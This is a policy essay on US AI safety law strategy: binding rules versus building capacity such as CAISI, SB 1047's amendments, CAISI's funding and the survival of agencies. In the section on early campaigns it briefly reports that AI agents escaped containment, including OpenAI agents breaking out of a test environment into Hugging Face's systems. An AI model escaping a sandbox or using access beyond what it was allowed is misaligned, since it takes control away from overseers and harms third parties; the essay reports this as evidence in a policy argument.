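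Critics of AI safety law also point to environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law from around 1970, federal agencies must study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The law was one of the main achievements of a highly successful environmental movement. Half a century later, its reviews delay wind and solar projects that would reduce carbon emissions, while some oil and gas projects have exemptions that similar renewable projects lack. Advocates can't control what happens to a law after it passes, and an established industry is often better placed to win exceptions. Proposals to license AI models resemble the environmental law because they would also require developers to get approval before going ahead.

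Other environmental rules have worked much better, however. The Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals plainly reduced harm. Design partly explains the difference. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a procedure rather than limiting pollution, and opponents can delay a project by suing over whether an agency followed it properly. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, notes that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act both ruled out lawsuits by private parties, which removes that source of delay. The Center for AI Policy's model bill was closer to NEPA, because it gave citizens a right to protest the agency's decisions and receive a timely answer. Its drafters wanted to stop companies from capturing the regulator, but opponents of a particular AI model could have used the same right to delay it.

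### Chances to legislate are rare

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is sceptical of most AI regulation but wants laws against catastrophic risks. In his essay, he answers Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who agreed that such laws were needed but opposed the actual bills. They objected that the bills used vague terms, that state governments lacked the resources to enforce them, and that the costs might fall hardest on small companies. Salib replies that the same could be said of any law, and that if a reasonable bill fails, the likely result is a worse law or none.

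Salib considered the RAISE Act, as it stood in June 2025, good enough. It required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against an "unreasonable" risk of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. Developers would choose their own precautions, but the state attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million. Critics wanted a uniform federal law instead. Salib answered that the first state law would have no others to conflict with, and that Congress could still override the states if bad laws multiplied.

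Salib was comparing a real bill with an imaginary better one, and by the same reasoning advocates should accept an office if a legislature offered one. The reasoning supports binding requirements only when lawmakers are ready to pass them and may not be ready again. Green-Lowe's estimate of how little attention Congress can give a proposal makes this easier to believe. A congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic, has one hour a year for each proposal.

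Events in late 2026 support both sides. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy told them that an AI bill would be impossible before the elections, and probably also in the "lame duck" session between the elections and the new Congress. Yet in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) had just described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a November post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) saw an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress, but added that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

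Interest in AI revived quickly, but Congress still hadn't passed a frontier safety law by early December. Salib's June 2025 prediction that no federal safety law was coming soon has held for 18 months. Advocates have gotten second chances sooner in the states. California enacted SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill.

Some writers who want federal action don't accept Salib's reliance on the states. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress must act because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) considers Congress unprepared and wants a bipartisan commission to work out solutions quickly, as earlier commissions did after the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But even Baird would require independent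 reviewers inside AI companies right away.

### Too little time for two steps

Even if another chance to legislate comes, it may come too late. Salib calls four years "an eternity" in AI, because language models went from useless curiosities to elite programmers in about that time. Green-Lowe estimated that a bill with massive support, introduced in May 2025, might produce working regulations by October 2027. Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass it. The agency would then have to hire staff, write detailed rules and give companies time to comply. Without that support already in place, Green-Lowe expected regulations to start changing companies' behaviour only around 2030.

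In the faster schedule, Congress uses nine of the 29 months and the agency about 20. Suppose the agency spends six of its months hiring and 14 writing rules and phasing them in. If Congress instead created the office first, the office could hire while Congress spent another nine months on the binding law. The total would be 9 + 9 + 14 = 32 months, only three months longer than doing everything in one law. But if two years passed before Congress took up the second bill, the total would be 56 months. The split between hiring and writing rules is invented, but changing it by a few months makes little difference compared with the length of the wait for a second law.

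A government can sometimes act faster without passing a law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop that demand as easily as this one made it, so it is a poor substitute for a law if the danger lasts, but it might still matter a good deal if the danger is a year away.

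Green-Lowe also fears that AI companies will grow too powerful to regulate, particularly once the armed forces depend on their software. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests that the US government could still impose heavy burdens on a leading developer in 2026. It doesn't show that Congress will be willing to do so once more of the economy and the military rely on these companies.

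### Whether a modest law ends the effort

Lawmakers who have passed one AI law may feel that they have dealt with the subject. Dickens gives this as a possible drawback of weak regulation, but also thinks a first law might make stricter ones seem more normal, and found historical examples of both. The most rigorous research Dickens found was a 1983 meta-analysis of experiments in which people were asked for a small favour before a larger one. The small request did not consistently make people more likely to agree to the larger one, and sometimes made them less likely. The experiments also tested individuals, so they are weak evidence of how Congress behaves.

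American lawmakers have so far kept pursuing stronger rules after passing modest ones. Illinois's audit requirement followed the publication requirements in California and New York. The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues counted would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The early laws may not have helped the later bills, since several legislatures were involved and alarming incidents happened in between, but they clearly didn't end the push for stronger rules.

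A first AI law makes later ones less likely if it gives companies a legal protection to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* warns against repeating the mistake of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Section 230 is still in force thirty years later, and courts have only recently begun to get around it by treating harmful features as defective products. A weak federal AI law that overrode state laws would give developers a similar protection to defend. A law that required developers to publish a safety plan, but didn't override state laws, would leave states free to go further. So would a law that only funded an office, although some lawmakers might consider that enough.

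### What early campaigns cost

Leicht argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the campaigns for binding rules after ChatGPT's release in 2022 made later campaigns harder. To justify strict rules for systems that didn't yet exist, advocates had to describe vivid dangers. Policy groups usually hedged their claims, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to think that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence of the time supported. When new evidence suggested the risk was still limited, advocates who had emphasized it lost credibility.

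The campaigns also tied AI safety to unpopular allies. European advocates mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the whole Act was in danger, they defended it alongside a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which helped opponents portray the bill as an attempt to slow AI down. Many critics kept opposing the bill after its sponsors made concessions. Leicht expected these critics to be more effective next time because they now knew each other and had tested their arguments.

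Leicht would have used those years to build, fund and codify the government's AI safety institutes. When the risks became more concrete, the institutes' recommendations would have carried weight with lawmakers.

Green-Lowe doubts that waiting would have avoided the opposition, which appears whenever somebody introduces a serious bill. By Green-Lowe's count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had those jobs without any AI safety campaign. Advocates who warned of catastrophe for years and proposed nothing would also have seemed insincere, and they would have had no practice when a good chance came. This is a strong reply about corporate lobbying, but it doesn't address the loss of credibility. Some of SB 1047's determined critics were also academics who favoured open-source AI, not lobbyists for large companies.

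The summer of 2026 brought the kind of visible danger that Leicht had advised waiting for. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations that a model would have to pass before release. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate, though perhaps not quickly.

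This supports Leicht's view that timing matters, and it shows that a company's opposition to binding rules can soften. But the earlier campaigns didn't prevent the change, and the federal bills that followed were the strongest yet. No one can know whether Congress would have gone further if advocates had been quieter in 2023. Leicht also accepts that the argument is weaker if AI becomes very dangerous suddenly, without smaller disasters first. Leicht thinks that if 2022 to 2024 was the only chance, advocates should have pushed harder.

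### The factual questions behind the dispute

People who agree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be can still disagree about priorities, because they give different answers to these questions:

- How soon will AI systems be able to cause a catastrophe? Green-Lowe and Salib think it may be within a few years, which leaves little time for a second law.
- Will smaller disasters come first? Leicht's advice to wait depends on visible warnings that arrive early enough for lawmakers to respond.
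- How long do lawmakers take to return to a subject, and does a modest first law make them return sooner or later?
- Do developers behave more safely when they only have to share information, or do they need to face penalties for unsafe conduct?
- How often does a badly aimed safety rule increase the danger, as in Alice's story, and how often does it merely waste money?
- Do early campaigns create lasting opponents, or do they only bring out opponents who would have fought any serious bill?

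## Is capacity cheaper to win?

In the worked example, building an office first was better only because lawmakers were more likely to approve an office than a rule. Congress's record in 2026 seems at first to support that assumption. On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which would codify CAISI. Broad rules for AI companies had made far less progress. The Center Square, a news service, reported that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber, even though the White House had proposed a blueprint for one in March.

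A committee vote is only one measure of how hard a proposal is to win. Advocates may also have to make concessions, find public money, wait for years or fight powerful companies. An office can be easy to win by one of these measures and hard by another.

### Why CAISI has so many supporters

CAISI's supporters disagree about much else in AI policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for CAISI to test advanced models and develop standards, although the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that these are only recommendations. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, without naming a sum. The signatories included a software industry trade association, the software company Workday, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies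 for laws against catastrophic AI risks.

Each of these groups can support CAISI for its own reasons. Safety groups want tests for dangerous abilities, software companies want customers to trust AI products, and the administration wants evaluations of Chinese models. A rule on frontier developers serves fewer such interests, and it usually gives a few very rich companies a reason to oppose it.

At the June session, members gave CAISI more work by voice vote, adding standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and monitoring of AI systems that do AI research on their own. But Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, withdrew two amendments, one to raise CAISI's authorized funding from $20 million to $100 million a year and one to lift the cap on technical experts. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, withdrew an amendment on appropriations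 and the reimbursement of loans. The committee agreed unanimously partly because it left the questions of money and staff for later.

Members left another dispute out of a bill that day. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill on measuring the energy and water that data centres use. Representative Luz Rivas had planned an amendment to help NIST study the effects on nearby communities, but she didn't offer it. She said the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did. The bill passed 34 to 1. Lopsided votes like these show that members accept a narrow text, but leave open how much more they would accept.

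### Committees have approved such an office before

Two congressional committees approved similar bills in 2024, but neither bill became law. Axios (2024) reported that on 31 July the Senate Commerce Committee backed a bill to establish the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Six weeks later the House Science Committee backed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a similar centre at NIST. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) listed it among nine AI bills that the committee passed that day with bipartisan support.

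At its July meeting, the Senate committee also approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. That binding rule became law in May 2025, while CAISI, whose bill the committee approved the same day, still has no statute. The comparison is imperfect, because the act protects very sympathetic victims and regulates platforms rather than frontier model developers.

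H.R. 9363 may fail in the same way. It had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It has still done better than the Great American AI Act, the much wider draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Transformer reports that the draft's preemption clause left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and that the two sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. The part that codifies CAISI could get through committee without the rest. This is probably the best evidence that a modest office is easier to win than a package of rules.

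### What SB 1047's sponsors gave up

California's SB 1047 is the usual example of how much effort a binding rule can take. Its supporters worked on the bill for most of 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had passed both chambers by 29 August, so only the governor's veto kept it from becoming law. Legislators had voted for safety duties with penalties even though their state is home, by Newsom's count, to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

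In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even outside high-risk settings. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work as an example, which fits the view that institutions should come first. But Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and reported signing more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

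The veto therefore shows that a broad frontier safety bill was hard to enact in 2024, but not that binding rules always are. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, link the controversy to particular provisions, such as new liability for developers, a requirement that they be able to shut models down, and a duty on cloud companies to monitor their customers. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

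Early versions of SB 1047 would also have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology, but the bill's sponsors dropped it before the bill reached the governor. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the division would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and issued guidance and standards. The early text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* let the division charge fees, but it could spend them only if the Legislature appropriated the money.

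On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to eliminate the division. The company said that the division's mandate was broad but vague and that such agencies lacked first-hand experience of building frontier models. It also warned that the division's wide discretion could harm startups and independent developers, depending on the division's opinions or politics. In the same letter Anthropic asked the state to give up most of its power to penalize companies before any harm occurred. Anthropic reasoned that the state would then no longer need the division, which existed largely to set the standards behind those penalties.

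Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, amended it in August, removing the division and changing the duties. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the division was removed because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

| Part of the bill | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
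|---|---|---|
| Separate office | Frontier Model Division | None. The existing Government Operations Agency would update the computing threshold, issue safety guidance and regulate auditors |
| Board of Frontier Models | Five members | Nine members, who would oversee the agency's work on the bill |
| Rules for auditors | Guidance that auditors could ignore | Binding regulations |
| Safety protocols and audit reports | Developers send full copies to the division | Developers publish redacted copies, and the Attorney General can ask for the full text |
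| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Civil penalties | Possible even if no harm occurs | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |

Developers still had to adopt a safety protocol, submit to audits and take reasonable care. The sponsors had weakened these duties but removed the separate office entirely. If capacity were always easier to win than rules, they would have had little reason to give up the office.

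The amendments are not a clean test, however. Some of the division's work went to another agency, which gained a stronger power over auditors than the division would have had. The division was also very different from CAISI. It would have defined standards and helped to enforce them, so companies had the same reasons to oppose it as to oppose the standards. H.R. 9363 avoids this opposition by giving CAISI's director no enforcement power.

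Removing the division gained the sponsors fairly little. In a second letter on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. It remained uneasy about the powers transferred to the Government Operations Agency. The change may also have won some votes in the Legislature. It did not satisfy CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, which thanked Newsom for the veto (CalChamber 2024).

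### Three years of flat funding

CAISI's budget has barely reflected its political support. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raised the total to about $15 million a year. Congress's instructions for the 2026 money, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research overall, but only "up to" $10 million of it on CAISI.

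President Trump asked for much more money for CAISI in the fiscal 2027 budget. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a July hearing, shows CAISI's budget rising to $27 million, an increase of about $16 million, with 34 new positions for AI work. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 53.8 percent, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two-thirds of that cut comes from one-time projects ending, but the request would also abolish a $175 million programme for small manufacturers and reduce research on quantum technology and biotechnology. Lawmakers who want to restore that funding have to find the money elsewhere, so they may resist an increase for CAISI even if they like its work.

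By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year appropriation for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October. CAISI's money comes through the annual bill that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies. Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the House committee approved its version in May by 32 to 28, with every Democrat opposed. The committee's Democrats say this version would give NIST's main research account, which funds CAISI, $725 million excluding community projects. That is $119 million less than in 2026.

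The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a group of five spending bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. According to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate version would spend about $81 billion, nearly $4 billion more than the House's. These disputes have little to do with AI, but however popular CAISI may be, it can't receive its annual appropriation until Congress settles them.

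In the meantime, the government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually holds agencies to the previous year's funding rate. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* gives its expiry date as 11 December and describes funding levels as unsettled. CAISI's rate would be $10 million, and the loan was meant to last only through fiscal 2026. Unless some of the loan is left or NIST moves money from elsewhere, CAISI may now have less to spend than it did a year ago, even though a House committee has backed it unanimously and the president has asked for nearly three times its appropriation.

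### Why the bill stops at $20 million

H.R. 9363 would authorize less than the president requested. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops a bill from allocating more to an agency than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Transformer also reports that the rule stopped larger amounts before anyone formally proposed them, but the committee's record shows that Obernolte offered the $100 million amendment and then withdrew it. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, told members he supported a higher figure but didn't want it to "undermine future progress on the bill".

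Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, raised the subject again on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He told the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that CAISI would probably need close to $100 million a year, and Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. By FedScoop's account, all three favoured more money within a month of the vote.

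### How much a capable CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to do the jobs the administration had already given it. A *limited* CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests and write baseline standards, but it would have to neglect many secondary tasks and could do little with industry or foreign partners. An *equipped* CAISI, which could do all of these jobs, would cost $84 million.

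The institute collected CAISI's tasks from the AI Action Plan and from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the renamed centre. It then estimated how many people each task would take, after talking to leading organizations that test AI models and comparing staff numbers at bodies such as UK AISI. In the $84 million version, the tasks fall into four groups:

- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
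- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the tests
- $10.2 million to share findings, work on international standards and coordinate with industry
- $3.5 million to bring experts into government

These add up to $52 million, not counting leadership and support staff. The institute added 10 percent to staff costs for other overhead, then set contracts and grants at 10 percent of the resulting sum and computing power at 8 percent. If *P* is the total cost of staff, the budget is *P* × 1.10 × 1.18, or about 1.3 × *P*. An $84 million budget therefore includes roughly $65 million for staff, more than three-quarters of the total.

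The institute assumed a salary of $195,200 per employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplied this by 1.8, a figure based on NIST's accounts, to get about $351,000 with benefits and other internal costs. Overhead, contracts and computing bring the total to roughly $456,000 per employee a year. The table uses that total to compare the sums under discussion. The staff numbers are rough calculations from the institute's published percentages, not its own headcounts.

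| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 44 |
| $26 million | Limited CAISI | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | Equipped CAISI | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 219 |

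On these assumptions, the bill that would make CAISI permanent would fund about three-quarters of even the limited version. The president's request would just cover it. But the administration prepared that request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models that the institute regards as a large jump in AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The estimate is plausible but rough. The institute also signed the April letter asking for more CAISI funding, so it has a position to defend. It used one salary for all staff, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. Some costs might also fall after the first few years, because a good test, once built, can last for years. On the other hand, if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing AI as Britain does, CAISI would receive about $850 million rather than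 $84 million.

Even $84 million is tiny by federal standards. It would buy roughly one F-35 fighter jet, and it is about a tenth of 1 percent of the House's $77.3 billion spending bill. But its supporters have to win it again every year, against programmes with longer-established and better-organized backers.

The executive branch could find some of the money without Congress. The Institute for Progress suggests moving funds within NIST's research account, about 70 percent of which it considers flexible, or using a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them or lend it staff. None of this requires a vote, but a later commerce secretary could reverse it as easily, and the House's cut to the research account would leave less to move. A bill called the EPIC Act would let companies and charities support NIST through a new foundation.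 The institute wants that money to go to fellowships and partnerships, and still expects CAISI's core work to need appropriations.

A binding rule can cost taxpayers much less than building capacity. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 estimated that enforcing it through the state's existing Justice Department would cost about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. Companies pay for most of the work when they write safety plans and report incidents, which saves the state money but gives them a reason to lobby against the rule. Advocates of capacity face fewer lobbyists but a harder budget process.

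### The cheap and expensive parts of capacity

A name and a mandate are the easy parts to win. The executive branch has already renamed the office without a vote in Congress, and H.R. 9363 would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. New tasks are nearly as easy to obtain, as the voice votes in June showed. A permanent statutory mandate is harder because the bill needs floor time in both chambers, but nobody on the House committee opposed the bill.

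Good pay is harder to win. Kratsios told the July hearing that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. NIST can already pay some senior scientists above the ordinary scale. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules. That is fairly generous for an office of 44 people, where they would make up about a third of the staff, but they would be only 8 percent of an office of 184. The cap matters most if Congress eventually provides the larger budget, and removing it would then take another change in the law.

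Powers to demand information may be the hardest part to get from Congress. The bills that the House Science Committee approved in June relied on cooperation. One would create a national database of flaws and failures in AI systems, but companies would report to it voluntarily. Compulsory reporting would be a binding requirement, and it would probably attract the opposition that such requirements usually do. States have been more willing to compel disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents. But no state has a testing office comparable to CAISI that could make full use of the reports.

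These differences change the earlier calculation, which combined a 50 percent chance of passing an office with the benefits of a well-informed one. A small, voluntary office might have that 50 percent chance but raise the odds of a good later rule only to 0.6. It would then be better than an early rule if *s* × *a*, the chance that the office survives and lawmakers act in time, were above 10.4/34, or about 0.31. An equipped office with compulsory powers might keep the full benefit but have the same 20 percent chance of passing as the rule, which would return the threshold to 0.62. With the earlier figures of 70 percent each for *s* and *a*, the product is 0.49, so the small office is still better than the early rule, but the strong one isn't. If a small office is also easier to dismantle or ignore, and *s* and *a* each fall to 50 percent, the product is 0.25 and the early rule is better than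 either office.

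## How can an office be hollowed out after it is created?

*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how presidents can weaken an agency without Congress abolishing it, by leaving its legal duties in place while taking away its ability to perform them. They can leave jobs unfilled, put temporary officials in charge, ignore the agency's experts, move its resources elsewhere, give its staff busywork, or damage its reputation. Presidents Nixon and Reagan's methods ranged from withholding money Congress had provided to deliberately understaffing agencies. Freeman and Jacobs consider the first Trump administration perhaps the most extreme recent case, but expect that a president of either party could do the same.

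Repealing a regulation is usually harder than hollowing out an office, mainly because officials normally have to announce a repeal, follow a legal procedure and defend the result in court, whereas they can leave a director's job empty without announcing it. The next administration can also reverse a repeal through the same process.

Courts rarely stop a president from hollowing out an agency. People usually challenge agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress exempted agency management and personnel from the act's rulemaking requirements, and the act generally doesn't apply to the president. Other laws protect the civil service, limit temporary appointments and restrict the withholding of funds, but Freeman and Jacobs found that presidents can work around all of them. They conclude that only Congress can stop a determined president, and that everything it might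 try faces serious political obstacles.

The article is about agencies that Congress has given a job to do. CAISI has no statute, so a president who sidelines it isn't even obstructing a duty that Congress imposed.

### Offices that start out weak

Some offices are weak from the day they open. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that opponents who can't prevent a new agency will bargain over its design instead. According to the student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, they want politicians to be able to interfere with the agency, and procedures that let them appeal and delay its decisions. Supporters make the design worse because they fear the other side will one day control the agency, so they protect it with rigid rules they would never choose on technical grounds. Moe's examples include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. Labour unions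 burdened it with awkward procedures, and business groups made sure its structure was fragmented.

An opponent of AI regulation might have requested some features of H.R. 9363, such as the five-year limit and the ban on regulators using what companies share. These features may have a more innocent purpose, since companies will probably tell more to an office that can't use the information against them. Whatever their purpose, the centre would start with little power for opponents to remove later.

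In a later article, *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe explains why a weak agency may still last. Passing a law in the United States takes a strong coalition because a bill can fail at so many points. Once the agency exists, the same obstacles protect it, because a much smaller group of supporters can block a bill to abolish it. CAISI has none of this protection because the executive branch created it without a bill.

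### How long agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 251 (59 percent) of the 426 agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. An agency's risk of termination rose by about 67 percent when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive branch created.

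Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, then estimated how an agency's design affects its lifetime. In this model, the chance that an agency lasts at least *t* years is

Φ((*u* − ln *t*) / 1.39)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *u* is a score based on the agency's features. An agency created by the executive branch, with none of the other features in the model, scores 2.26. Creation by statute adds 0.49, and regulatory work adds 0.94. Half of agencies with a given score should last longer than *e*^*u* years. The table applies Lewis's formula to four kinds of agency.

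| Kind of agency | *u* | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created by the executive, doesn't regulate | 2.26 | 10 years | 68% |
| Created by statute, doesn't regulate | 2.75 | 16 years | 79% |
| Created by the executive, regulates | 3.20 | 25 years | 87% |
| Created by statute, regulates | 3.69 | 40 years | 93% |

CAISI is most like the agencies in the first row. Their 68 percent chance of lasting five years is close to the 70 percent assumed in the earlier worked example for *s*, the chance that an office survives.

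Regulators last much longer than other agencies, which is a reason to doubt that a modest testing office is the safe choice. But Lewis included regulatory work in the model mainly to account for the different politics around different kinds of agency. Regulators may last longer because they deal with well-organized industries and interest groups, so giving CAISI power over developers wouldn't necessarily make it last 15 years longer.

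The data have other limits. They end in 1997 and leave out offices too small to appear in the government's official manual, which may include offices like CAISI. They also measure only whether an agency exists, so an agency that merely changes its name or moves to another department counts as a survivor, as does one with no permanent director and no influence.

### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

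Lewis also found that agencies lasted longer when their leaders served fixed terms, although the evidence for this was weaker. Congress has often combined fixed terms with a rule that the president can fire a commissioner only for a reason such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission.

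According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent, and members of dozens of similar commissions may now lose their protection from being fired without cause. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to fire anyone who uses it. That power includes issuing binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

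The ruling didn't change CAISI's position, because no statute had ever protected its director. It matters more for the independent AI regulator some advocates want. The president could probably fire the members of an AI commission at will if the commission could write binding rules for developers. A board that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to protection, but the Court didn't define the limits of executive power. Regulators have tended to last longer than other agencies, but regulatory powers now also give the president more control over an agency's leaders.

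Congress can still make it harder for a president to run a commission alone. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate approval of the commission's members, a minimum number of them present for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs minority-party support. These rules would also slow the commission down. If a regulator has to respond within days of a model's release, a supermajority rule might harm it as much as a hostile president would.

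The Court also left open whether the president can directly fire lower-ranking officials, and the ruling may affect civil service protections. For a testing office, that question could matter more than the fate of commissioners, because the office's value depends on its technical staff.

### CAISI's first two years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Britain's AI Safety Summit. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it that August, and the institute later evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

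The Commerce Department's reporting rule originated in the same few days. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models, and the department proposed a detailed rule in September 2024. It had not finished the rule when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the order on his first day.

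The office therefore outlasted the rule, which is some evidence against the idea that institutional capacity is always more fragile than rules. But the department never finished the rule, so officials did not have to undo it openly, which makes the comparison less informative. Both depended on a president's support and neither had its own statute, which may have mattered more than whether the measure was an office or a rule.

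The Trump administration kept the institute but gave it a new name in June 2025 and new priorities. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI:

- helping AI spread through the US economy
- encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

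The list doesn't mention catastrophic risks or loss of control over AI systems. "Secure deployment" is broad enough to cover some of the same testing, but CAISI's staff now had less reason to focus mainly on those dangers.

### Four months of upheaval

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him almost immediately. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork and other steps to join. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

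Other accounts say the White House dismissed Burns. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer says he was four days into the job and that hostility towards Anthropic was part of the reason for his removal. The sources disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had really started, but they agree that he lost the post quickly.

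Fall appeared to be a credible replacement. According to MeriTalk, he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent almost four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization. The greater damage may have been to recruitment. CAISI most needs to hire researchers from frontier companies, and they had now seen that having worked at the wrong company could end a government career in its first week.

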